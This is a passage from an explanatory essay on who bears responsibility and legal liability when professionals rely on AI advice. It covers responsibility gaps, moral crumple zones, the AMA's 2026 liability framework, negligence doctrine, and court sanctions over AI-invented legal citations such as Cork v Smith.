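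Some reply that no responsibility gap exists, because people chose to build, buy or use the system. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, Deborah Johnson (2015) argued that whether a gap appears depends on how people choose to assign responsibility, and that the technology's complexity doesn't determine this. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard (2021) argued that people's existing ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with AI.

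The reply works well against Matthias's point about prediction. A developer can't say which electrocardiograms its software will misread, but if tests show an error rate of 4%, it can predict about 4,000 wrong readings in every 100,000. The developer knowingly sells a product that will make those mistakes, and the hospital knowingly buys it. Both can fairly be held accountable for that choice.

A person can have to answer for a choice without being to blame, though. Suppose the software prevents far more harm than it causes, the developer disclosed its error rate, the hospital tested it, and the doctor checked the trace. A patient can still bleed because of a false reading, even though nobody acted badly. People already accept that vaccines can, in rare cases, cause a serious reaction without anyone being at fault. The patient needs an explanation, compensation and perhaps a correction to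 the software, all of which can be provided without finding someone to blame.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, 2021) therefore divides the problem into four gaps. The examples in the table apply these distinctions to the blood thinner.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who can fairly be blamed | Everyone took reasonable care, and the patient still bled |
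| Moral accountability | People who can understand and explain their own conduct | The doctor can say only that the machine is usually right |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to citizens | A public hospital can't explain its choice because the test results are secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know in advance that preventing the harm is their job | Nobody retests the software after an update |

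The last gap is the most useful for an organisation to look for, because closing it can prevent the harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argued that the gaps have organisational and legal causes as well as technical ones, and can occur with systems that don't learn. Cigna's PxDx, for example, only matched codes. But if former employees are right that doctors signed denials without opening the files, those doctors could not have explained why a particular patient's test was unnecessary.

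### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

It is often hard to say who is responsible for a decision because many people contributed to it. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political scientist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands, writing about officials who each contribute a little to a policy. He preferred to ask what each individual did and could have done. He argued that holding the person at the top responsible for everything ignores what that person could know, and that holding the whole organisation responsible excuses its individual members.

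The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She identified three other barriers to accountability: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and companies claiming ownership of their software while disclaiming liability for it. All four still apply to AI advice. The Minab strike shows how a task shared among many hands can go undone. Some military staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, while its maker, Palantir, said this was not its responsibility.

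With many contributors, blame can also settle on one person who had little control. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) takes its name from the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. A valve stuck open, but a control panel light indicated that it had closed, because the light showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. The operators acted on this and other misleading readings, and received much of the blame.

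The term "moral crumple zone" is easy to overuse. It applies when a person's share of the blame exceeds their share of the control. It does not apply to a doctor who had the trace, the time and the authority to disagree but never looked, even if the software was also wrong. A job description creates a crumple zone, even before anything has gone wrong, if it makes a reviewer "fully responsible" for 150 outputs a day when the reviewer has time to check only 70.

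*When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) describes a related problem, "unowned judgment", in which AI shapes a decision that no person or institution is prepared to defend. The paper's main example is peer review. A reviewer may use AI to polish their own criticisms, or may submit the model's criticisms without being able to evaluate them. Rules against using AI can treat both cases alike. In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICML used hidden prompts to catch reviewers who broke its rules on AI, and rejected hundreds of submissions over apparent violations. Ye points out that detecting AI use reveals little about whether a reviewer could defend the review.

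Ye proposes checkpoints at which a named person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to challenges and take responsibility for corrections. For the doctor, the natural checkpoint is the prescription. The proposal is untested, and a checkpoint can easily become a formality. A hospital could find out whether it works by asking doctors, without warning, to explain a few recent prescriptions with the trace in front of them.

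### Whom observers blame

Experiments offer some support for Elish's argument. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one of them made a mistake, people blamed that one more than the other. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than when it alone was at fault. A doctor who accepts a false reading from software is in a similar position, because both have made a mistake.

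People sometimes blame the AI too. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha ran two experiments on bail decisions with 200 participants each. Participants blamed an AI about as much as a human for the same task. But they assigned the human more of the kinds of responsibility that concern present and future duties, and they expected both to justify their decisions. In *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone* (2020), Hohenstein and Jung found the reverse of Elish's pattern. When conversations with AI-suggested replies went badly, participants gave the AI some of the blame that would otherwise have gone to their human partner.

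Two experiments measured how laypeople, who might serve as jurors, judge doctors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 American adults read about a physician whose treatment harmed a patient. They judged the physician more favourably for accepting an AI's recommendation of standard care than for rejecting it, but rejecting a recommendation of unusual care brought no similar benefit. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain haemorrhage. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI had detected the haemorrhage, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too.

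The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the AI's answer changed how people judged the mistake. This is partly reasonable, because a correct warning gave the radiologist a reason to look again. But a radiologist who learns of such results may start accepting warnings to avoid blame, including false warnings that lead to unnecessary treatment. Most of these studies used written stories, and all of them measured whom people blame, which may differ from who deserves blame. A hospital that wants fair judgements should have its review board assess what the doctor could see and do before the board learns how the case ended.

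### Matching duties to the ability to prevent harm

A fairer way to divide responsibility is to give each duty to whoever can best prevent the harm. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed an economic version of this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), where he asked who could avoid an accident most cheaply. Suppose the software misreads traces from one common model of electrocardiograph. The developer could find this with a $100,000 test, while 300 hospitals testing separately at $5,000 each would spend $1.5 million, so the developer should run the test. But if the misreadings come from how one hospital's staff place the electrodes, that hospital can find the cause for $5,000, while the developer would have to visit all 300 to do the same.

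Three documented failures show how the best-placed party can differ. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) examines all three as examples of an "accountability vacuum", in which laws may apply but the parties have not clearly divided the duties.

An American algorithm for choosing patients who needed extra care used past medical spending as a measure of need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that the algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients, because the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor who saw one patient's score could not have noticed the bias, but the developer chose the measure and could have tested it.

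The hospital was better able to check the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on records from the University of Michigan's hospital and found that it had missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Any large hospital that bought the model could have run a similar test on its own records before relying on it.

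In Thailand, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed clinics that used an AI to screen eye photographs for damage from diabetes. The system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images that nurses submitted, often because of poor lighting. Managers who knew the rooms could have foreseen this problem more easily than a developer on another continent, provided the developer had told them what the system needed.

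The table applies the principle to the electrocardiogram software. The buyer chooses the product and signs the contract for the hospital, and the manager runs the department that uses it.

| | Knows | Controls | Should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it built and tested the software, and which traces the software tends to misread | Design, warnings and updates | Accurate error rates, disclosure of known weaknesses, and correction of faults |
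| Buyer | The hospital's patients and equipment, and the terms of the contract | Choice of product, local testing, and whether to stop using it | Buying on good evidence and testing on the hospital's own traces |
| Manager | Caseloads, staff skills and override rates | Staffing, training, targets and screen layout | Giving doctors the trace, enough time and freedom to disagree |
| User | The patient's symptoms, history and wishes, and what the trace shows | The prescription, and whether to ask a cardiologist | Comparing the reading with the trace and explaining the prescription |

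One party's failure doesn't excuse another's. If the developer hid a weakness and the doctor ignored a clearly normal trace, each should answer for their own failure. A party also can't escape responsibility by staying ignorant. A hospital that never tests its software doesn't know the local error rate, but it could have found out at a reasonable cost. So when an organisation fills in such a table, what each party could have known matters more than what it knew.

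Some tasks depend on several parties. After an update, only the developer knows what changed, only the buyer can demand a new test, and only the manager can pause the software in the department. Each may assume that another has dealt with the update. The hospital should therefore name one person for each duty and give that person the budget and authority to perform it. Professional bodies can help with work that is too large for an individual doctor. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports that Nicholson Price and colleagues advise physicians to press their professional organisations to evaluate the algorithms used in their field.

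People may also hide their use of AI. Ye cites interviews with journalists in Chinese newsrooms who hid it because colleagues might see it as laziness. A doctor who expects criticism for consulting an AI may leave it out of the notes, and nobody could then establish whether the developer, the hospital or the doctor was responsible for a mistake. To assign responsibility accurately, organisations need to let people disclose ordinary use of AI without penalty.

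### The American Medical Association's framework

The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest physicians' organisation, published its own framework for allocating responsibility on 29 October 2026, a date inferred from *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026). According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the framework assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and the healthcare organisations that deploy clinical AI. The AMA argues that physicians can't be the only safeguard for patients because they have little say over how developers build these tools or how organisations introduce them.

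*The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports the American Medical Association's (AMA) principle that accountability should fall on the party best placed to understand a tool's risks and to prevent or reduce the harm, which is close to Calabresi's principle. Jesse Ehrenfeld, speaking for the AMA in an interview with TechNation, said this party will often be the developer, the vendor, the implementer or whoever bought the technology.

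*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes how the AMA turned the idea into requests for legislation in November. The AMA wants federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires physicians to use a particular product and its errors cause harm, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible.

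The rule on required products fits the control condition, since a doctor who can't refuse a tool shouldn't answer for the choice to use it. Disclosure would give doctors and hospitals information that only the developer has now. Compulsory insurance would protect patients, because a small company may not have the money to compensate them.

The protection for physicians who use a product "as intended" is harder to judge. It is fair in the AMA's example, where an AI makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which the physician may be unable to verify. But a doctor might also accept a false reading when a normal trace is on the same screen. That doctor would get no protection if the intended use includes comparing the two, but would be protected if it only means opening the software and reading the result, even though the doctor could have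 prevented the harm in seconds. Legislators could avoid protecting doctors in such cases by limiting the protection to physicians who lacked the evidence, time or authority to check.

The AMA also has a policy that AI should support physicians' judgement and not replace it, according to the title of an AMA announcement. An organisation can consistently ask that physicians keep the decision and that others pay when the tool misleads them, but only if the physicians had no real chance to catch the error. If they did, they should answer for the decision.

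#### Indemnity clauses

*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. In such a clause, one party promises to cover another's losses from a claim. Suppose a patient wins $1 million, and a court holds the developer responsible for 60% of the harm and the hospital for 40%. If the hospital had agreed to indemnify the developer, the hospital would pay the whole $1 million. The contract would undo the court's allocation and give the developer less reason to fix the fault.

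Smaller buyers are particularly exposed. Vendors routinely include broad disclaimers, according to Medical Economics (2026), and many practices sign contracts without knowing what happens if a recommendation contributes to an error. A hospital with more bargaining power can ask the vendor to indemnify it, though ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* notes that vendors may resist broad indemnities.

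An indemnity can be fair. If a developer warns that it has tested its software only on adults and a hospital uses it on children, the hospital created that risk and can reasonably cover it. A buyer can check each clause against the allocation table. Whoever controls a risk should bear its cost, and a clause that moves the cost to someone else needs a good reason.

#### Who wants whom to be responsible

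The AMA represents physicians, so its framework is one side's proposal. It has called liability "a top issue for physicians", and its requests would reduce their exposure. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline doctors, took a different view. Ehrenfeld told Law360 that under the federation's principles only the physician should be liable for harm, whereas the AMA favours shared liability. Ehrenfeld opposes the federation's position, but Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, was also surprised by how much the federation emphasised physicians. Cohen suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly, and also mentioned developers.

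Other groups also prefer arrangements that suit them. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, because hospitals find it hard to identify flaws in software they can't inspect. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, has asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Each argument has some merit, but together they could leave nobody monitoring the software, which is the active responsibility gap again. The FDA can't close this gap alone, because it oversees only software that counts as a medical device.

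The dispute is sharpest over AI agents, which act with less supervision. Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, described "a standoff" between health systems and the leading AI developers over who will control the agents and be responsible for them. He told Newsweek's health summit that in most states the healthcare provider is currently liable. Hospitals worry that an agent might act outside their protected systems and expose patients' records, and clinicians may not know why it made a particular decision.

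Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance, and Anderson said that Utah was considering shared liability. According to Tanner, Anderson sees this as a possible sign that more technology companies will accept some of the liability. Insurance could also improve safety if the insurer charges more for products that make more mistakes, because the developer would then pay for its errors even when no patient sues.

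### When the AI alone is more accurate

All these allocations assume that a person should make the final decision. That assumption is harder to defend when the AI alone is more accurate than a person using its advice, as several of the medical studies found.

The case against human overrides is older than modern AI. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas or other fixed rules. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the rules did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, and the experts in only 6–16%.

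In the earlier example, the software was right in 90 of 100 cases, and the doctor who weighed its advice was right in about 78. Suppose one wrong diagnosis in 200 leads to a death. Across 100,000 patients, leaving the decision with doctors would then mean about 12,000 more wrong diagnoses and 60 more deaths. A hospital that defends this arrangement because it wants someone to be accountable would have to justify those deaths to the patients' families.

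The calculation treats every mistake as equally harmful. In the example, the doctor wrongly rejects good advice about 18 times in 100 cases and catches between 5 and 6 of the software's errors. The overrides would still do more good than harm if the errors they caught were more than about three times as dangerous as the ones they introduced. This could happen if the software's rare mistakes are bizarre and the doctor's are minor, but a hospital should measure how harmful each kind of error is before relying on that assumption.

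*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarises a commentary in the Annals of Internal Medicine by Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard. They argue that AI should not replace the doctor. They accept that it can match or exceed doctors at some tasks, such as making diagnoses from written cases, but argue that treatment is different because it has no single correct answer. Patients often differ from the people in clinical trials and may have different goals. A doctor may therefore be right to depart from the textbook answer, but "someone must answer for that deviation". They also argue that a doctor who will answer for the result, and who expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose".

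Their distinction between diagnosis and treatment is important, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose a blood thinner prevents 20 strokes a year among 1,000 patients who have atrial fibrillation, and causes 10 serious bleeds among any 1,000 people who take it. Let *p* be the probability that this patient has atrial fibrillation, and let *w* be how bad the patient considers a serious bleed compared with a stroke. The drug is worth taking when

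$$20p > 10w, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{w}{2}$$

A patient who thinks a bleed is half as bad as a stroke should take the drug if *p* is above 25%. One who thinks they are equally bad should take it only if *p* is above 50%, and one who thinks a bleed is more than twice as bad should refuse it even if the diagnosis is certain. Better software gives a better estimate of *p*, but it can't determine *w*, which depends on what the patient cares about.

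This supports Parsons and Rodman against handing treatment over to a system that considers only the diagnosis. But *w* belongs to the patient, so the argument supports giving the patient a say more directly than it supports giving the doctor one. An AI could also ask patients about their priorities, and some might answer it more frankly. The doctor's advantage would then have to come from understanding the patient's circumstances or from having a stake in the outcome. Having a stake can make doctors more careful, but it can also lead them to order unnecessary tests to protect themselves from complaints. The commentary's argument doesn't establish whether it improves treatment overall, which is an empirical question.

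The argument is also weaker for questions of fact. Whether a trace shows atrial fibrillation doesn't depend on what the patient wants. If the software alone reads traces better than the available doctors do, even when they use it, a hospital could treat the software's reading as final and have the doctor and patient decide on treatment. The hospital would then answer for the reading, as it does for a laboratory result, and the doctor would still answer for the prescription. The hospital would also need to test the software regularly and compensate patients harmed by its mistakes.

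Doctors need some way to object even then, because they sometimes know a decisive fact that is missing from the software's data. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in 1954. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula. But people can see such exceptions where there are none, as the American bail judges apparently did when they overrode an algorithm and mostly did no better than chance.

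A hospital could therefore let a doctor override the software's reading when the doctor names a fact the software lacked, such as a loose electrode, and send other disagreements to a cardiologist. It should also measure how often each kind of override is right. A complete ban would also prevent good overrides, like those made by the best bail judges.

Courts have further reasons to keep a person making the decision. A judge passing sentence has to consider punishment and mercy as well as the risk of reoffending, and a more accurate prediction would help only in assessing that risk. A defendant can also expect reasons from someone with the authority to change the result.

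Parsons and Rodman argue that clinicians own a decision only if they still reason it through and have a stake in how it turns out. Many workplaces would not meet that condition. A doctor who signs the software's readings without time to consider them has a stake in the outcome but hasn't done the reasoning. Keeping that doctor in place would mainly ensure that there was someone to blame, and would preserve neither the software's accuracy nor the doctor's judgement.

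## Who is liable when a professional relies on wrong advice

When wrong advice harms a patient or client, the usual claim against the professional is negligence. Perrault, a London tax disputes lawyer, observes in the Law Gazette that courts and regulators are applying professionals' existing duties to work that involves AI, not creating a separate standard of care.

### The steps of a negligence claim

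Suppose a patient bleeds after taking an unnecessary blood thinner and sues the doctor. English and American courts follow roughly the same steps to decide whether the doctor is liable, though the details vary between countries.

The patient must show that the doctor owed them a duty of care. Doctors owe one to their patients and lawyers to their clients, so this is rarely disputed.

The court then sets the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent professional would have done in the same situation. In England, doctors usually meet it if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what they did, a rule from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). Since *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), that opinion must also withstand logical analysis. A doctor who signed the software's reading without looking at the trace therefore couldn't rely only on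 everyone in the department doing the same.

Breach means falling below the standard. The American judge Learned Hand suggested a test for carelessness in 1947. A person is careless if they skip a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability *P* of the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose 4% of the software's "atrial fibrillation" readings are false, a doctor who looks at the trace for one minute catches 70% of them, and 1% of patients who take the drug unnecessarily have a serious bleed. Looking at the trace then prevents a bleed in 0.04 × 0.70 × 0.01 of cases, or about one in 3,600. Preventing one bleed therefore takes about 60 hours of a doctor's time, which costs $12,000 at $200 an hour. A serious bleed does far more than $12,000 worth of harm, so skipping the look is careless. Courts seldom do this arithmetic when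 they judge professionals, but it explains why they are hard on those who skip quick checks.

To prove causation, the patient must usually show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. If the doctor never looked, the patient will probably succeed when a careful look catches 70% of false readings, but will probably fail when the error is so subtle that a careful look catches only 20%. So the harder an output is to check, the less likely someone who failed to check it is to have to pay. Some American states instead compensate patients for a lost chance.

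Finally, the patient must have suffered a loss that the law compensates, such as an injury or lost earnings.

### Following and rejecting advice

A doctor can follow or reject the software's reading, and the reading can be right or wrong.

| | The reading was right | The reading was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor followed it | No claim, even if the doctor never looked at the trace | Liable if a competent doctor would have looked and would probably have seen the mistake |
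| The doctor rejected it | Liable if a competent doctor would have accepted it and the drug would probably have prevented a stroke | No claim, even if the doctor was guessing |

In two of the four cases, a careless doctor avoids liability because the carelessness causes no harm. A hospital that has never faced a claim therefore can't conclude that its doctors are checking the advice.

In the other two cases, the patient's lawyer can ask why the doctor trusted a machine if the patient had a bleed, or why the doctor ignored it if the patient had a stroke. In principle, the court judges whether the decision was reasonable at the time, not whether it turned out to be right, so a doctor who compared the reading with the trace and noted what they saw has a good defence in both cases. In practice, everyone in the courtroom knows how the case ended, and that can influence how they judge the decision.

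Records can make this dilemma worse. In the earlier example, either the doctor or the software was right, but not both, in 34 cases, and the software was right in 27 of them. A doctor who can't tell which cases are which will make fewer mistakes by following the software. But if the doctor records an answer before seeing the advice, the notes will show that the doctor gave up a correct diagnosis in the other seven cases. This is a drawback of a workflow that otherwise helps people judge independently. A hospital could reduce it by having doctors also record why they changed their minds.

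### How the standard may change

For now, professionals are unlikely to be negligent just because they didn't use AI. Cripps' *When is it negligent for a professional to use or ignore AI?* (2026) suggests that this depends on whether a reasonably competent professional would have used it in the client's interests. Relevant factors include whether AI would have materially improved the work's quality, speed or cost, or reduced the risk of error. As AI becomes established in a profession, not using it may come to fall below the standard of care.

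Courts have sometimes required more than a profession's usual practice. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts could have warned them about. Few tugs carried radios for this purpose, but the court still found the owners at fault, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. A patient could make the same argument against a hospital that didn't use software shown in a trial elsewhere to find more cancers. The hospital could reply that the trial doesn't prove the software would work on its own patients.

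Courts may also change how much checking they expect. Perrault thinks they may ask whether a reasonably competent solicitor using such tools would have spotted the problem. If an AI became as dependable as a laboratory test, a competent professional might reasonably stop checking each result, and would need a better reason to reject one. But any decision to check less should depend on evidence about the particular tool and task. According to Cripps, a professional who tells the client about using AI must still choose and supervise it carefully.

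### Invented law in court

Law is the best-documented field because lawyers file their work with a judge, who can check the citations and publishes a ruling. But most of the published rulings concern lawyers' duties to the court, not negligence claims by their clients.

#### *Mata v Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee. In March 2023, his lawyers filed a brief opposing the airline's request to dismiss the case, and it cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had done the research, and another signed the brief without reading the decisions. When Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the decisions and the court asked for copies, Mata's lawyers filed texts that ChatGPT had also made up.

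The judge found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. Gan's *The AI Accountability Reckoning* reports that they and their firm had to pay $5,000 and notify every judge they had falsely named as an author of an invented opinion.

#### *Ayinde v Haringey*

In June 2025, the High Court in London considered two cases together. In the first, a barrister for a homeless man suing Haringey council had cited five cases that did not exist. The barrister denied using AI to find them. In the second, a client had used AI to research a claim for £89 million, and his solicitor relied on the research without checking it. Eighteen of the 45 authorities cited did not exist.

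The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It also found grounds for contempt proceedings against the barrister but chose not to start them. The court's general guidance, which matters more to other professionals, is that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the government's database of legislation, before using them in their work. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on a colleague's AI research. Managing partners and heads of chambers must take practical steps to make sure lawyers comply, and courts may ask what they did.

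#### *Cork v Smith*

*Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Mullen, 2026) gives the fullest account of how such a mistake happens. The law firm Pinsent Masons had asked the High Court to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to a replacement, which is normally routine. The draft order also released the practitioner from liability, and Judge Mullen asked what power the court had to grant that release for liquidations.

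A junior solicitor put the question to an AI program the firm was piloting. It produced text for a rule 12.37(5) that gave the court exactly this power, but the real rule 12.37(5) is about who may apply. The program's answers included repeated warnings to verify the wording on the government's legislation website before filing. The last warning came at 2.42 pm on 30 March 2026, and the solicitor sent the letter at 2.51 pm with the quotation marks removed but the wording unchanged.

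Two lawyers senior to the solicitor had approved the letter. The partner read it, assumed the quotation was accurate and replied that it looked "good to go". The senior associate then gave it only a cursory review because the partner had already checked it. Neither knew that the solicitor had used AI. Nobody had looked up the rule, and because the application was uncontested, there was no opposing lawyer to notice the error.

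The judge looked up the rule and asked where the words came from. When the solicitor pasted the real text into the program, its reply said that the quoted wording did not exist and recommended admitting this. But the solicitor then asked it to explain why the firm had cited the rule. The senior associate assumed that the first letter was based on real research, and suggested describing the wording as a summary "drawn from X Y and Z". The solicitor copied this into the program, which replaced X, Y and Z with provisions. The second letter therefore gave the court reasons that nobody had considered when writing the first.

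Mullen accepted that the two senior lawyers had not meant to mislead the court, and publicly admonished them and the firm. The firm had already reported itself to the solicitors' regulator and agreed to pay its former clients' extra costs. The judge found the junior solicitor's conduct "very troubling" but thought contempt proceedings would be disproportionate, and did not name the solicitor. An honest explanation and an apology in the second letter might have ended the matter, apart from the costs. Menzies (2026), in *AI in practice*, draws the same lesson for accountants, and adds that invented answers may be more likely in specialised areas where an AI has less material to draw on.

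### When a firm's policies protect it

Under Rule 11, federal courts in the United States normally hold a law firm jointly responsible when one of its lawyers files something without a reasonable check. In two cases, the firm's own precautions helped it avoid a sanction.

The first is *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. A partner at Butler Snow used ChatGPT to find citations and added them to two motions that a junior colleague had drafted. The colleague checked only the grammar of the additions before signing and filing the motions, because he did not normally check citations from his seniors. The head of the group, whose name appeared on both motions, briefly scanned one and assumed that whoever added a citation had verified it. The result was the same in *Cork v Smith*, where senior lawyers had trusted a junior.

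The judge reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the bodies that license them. They also had to send the order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in every pending case. But the judge released the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI since June 2023 and required written permission for this kind of research. After the mistake, it paid another firm to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings. Rule 11 did not cover these motions, so the judge used a power that requires something close to bad faith, and found that the firm had acted reasonably.

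*Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), a Delaware case, concerned a brief that a lawyer had revised with AI and filed without verifying it. When the other side pointed out invented quotations, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate accounts of the cases. Under the court's own version of Rule 11, his firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, had to produce its AI policies and show "exceptional circumstances" to avoid joint responsibility.

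The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that in November 2026, Vice Chancellor Will treated these safeguards as exceptional circumstances and ordered only the lawyer, who had chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500.

It is reasonable to treat a careful firm better than a careless one. But if a policy and a course are enough, firms have more reason to write policies than to find out whether anyone follows them. Pinsent Masons also had a policy that told staff to check AI output, and it was still publicly admonished. The trial with Pakistani physicians is also discouraging about general AI training. Courts could instead ask whether a firm had sampled its own filings for false citations before anyone complained.

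Courts also divide responsibility among lawyers. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that five lawyers had signed filings with invented or misrepresented authorities. It released one from further sanctions and penalised the other four in proportion to their roles. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which the judge fined two lawyers but not a third, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

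### How many cases there are

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains the main international database of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Some of the decisions led to warnings and others to penalties. The database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026). A year earlier, it listed about 380.

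People representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries, and lawyers appear in 587. The lawyers' cases rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and there were already 361 in 2026 by early October. Only 117 of the lawyers' entries name the AI. About half of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, but roughly 30 to 40 mention products sold to lawyers, so a firm that bans only ChatGPT will miss some of the problem.

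In Britain, Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* reached 100 entries in October 2026, including suspected and disputed ones. On Lee's provisional count, 64% involved people or companies without a lawyer, or lawyers representing themselves, and 18% involved lawyers or law firms acting for others. Neither collection gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many invented citations went unnoticed.

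### Why clients may have no negligence claim

The lawyers in these cases clearly fell below the standard of care, but their clients would have struggled to prove a loss. The court dismissed Mata's claim because he had sued too late, and citing real cases would probably not have saved it. The Delaware lawyer's clients won their dispute. In Alabama, the lawyers had cited invented authorities for points that real ones supported. The judge called this "a stroke of pure luck" and refused to count it in their favour. Court sanctions and professional discipline can punish carelessness that did no provable harm, while negligence law usually can't.

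Perrault expects negligence claims to come from less obvious mistakes, such as a contract clause that looks sound but weakens the client's position, or a summary that omits an important qualification. These mistakes do more damage because searching for a case name doesn't reveal them. Hill Dickinson's *Professional negligence* (2026) describes an intermediate example, in which a British tax tribunal imposed extra verification requirements after finding inaccuracies in AI-written case summaries.

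### Doctors and mock jurors

Medicine has far fewer rulings. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha's 2024 review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* relied mainly on cases about ordinary software because courts had decided so few about AI. They found 51 cases in which software had allegedly contributed to a physical injury. Patients may not know that a doctor used AI, and many malpractice claims settle without a ruling. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to judge invented cases.

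Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in 2019 that the law discourages doctors from making full use of good AI. A doctor who provides standard care is usually safe from liability, so the least risky way to use AI is to confirm what the doctor would have done anyway. A doctor who follows an unusual but better AI recommendation risks a claim if the patient is harmed.

Tobia and colleagues' experiment supports only part of this. Accepting an AI's recommendation of standard care protected the physician, as Price and colleagues would expect, but accepting an unusual recommendation left the physician no worse off than rejecting it. Tobia and colleagues concluded that the risk of liability may do less to discourage doctors from using AI than people feared.

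Bernstein and colleagues' experiment on the missed brain haemorrhage also included a version without AI, in which 56% of participants sided with the patient. That share rose to 73% when the AI disagreed with the radiologist and fell to 50% when it agreed. The fall could be due to chance, so the experiment shows more clearly that the AI's disagreement hurt the radiologist than that its agreement helped.

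When participants learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share siding with the patient after a correct alarm fell from 73% to 49%. The effect was smaller in a second story about lung cancer. A hospital that measures how often its software raises false alarms can therefore protect its doctors as well as its patients, because a court can then see why a competent doctor might reject an alarm.

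Participants in such experiments read a short account of a case alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case together, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often doctors would lose in court.

### Employers

An employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence in the course of their work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. This vicarious liability usually gives a patient a defendant with enough money or insurance to pay damages. But many American hospitals work with doctors who are independent contractors, and may not be vicariously liable for them.

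A hospital can also be negligent itself, for example if it buys software without testing it or gives doctors too little time to read the traces. Suing the hospital for its own negligence may be better for patients when the doctor could not have caught the error. It also makes it harder to turn the doctor into a moral crumple zone, because the court has to examine decisions the doctor didn't control.

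### Developers in the European Union

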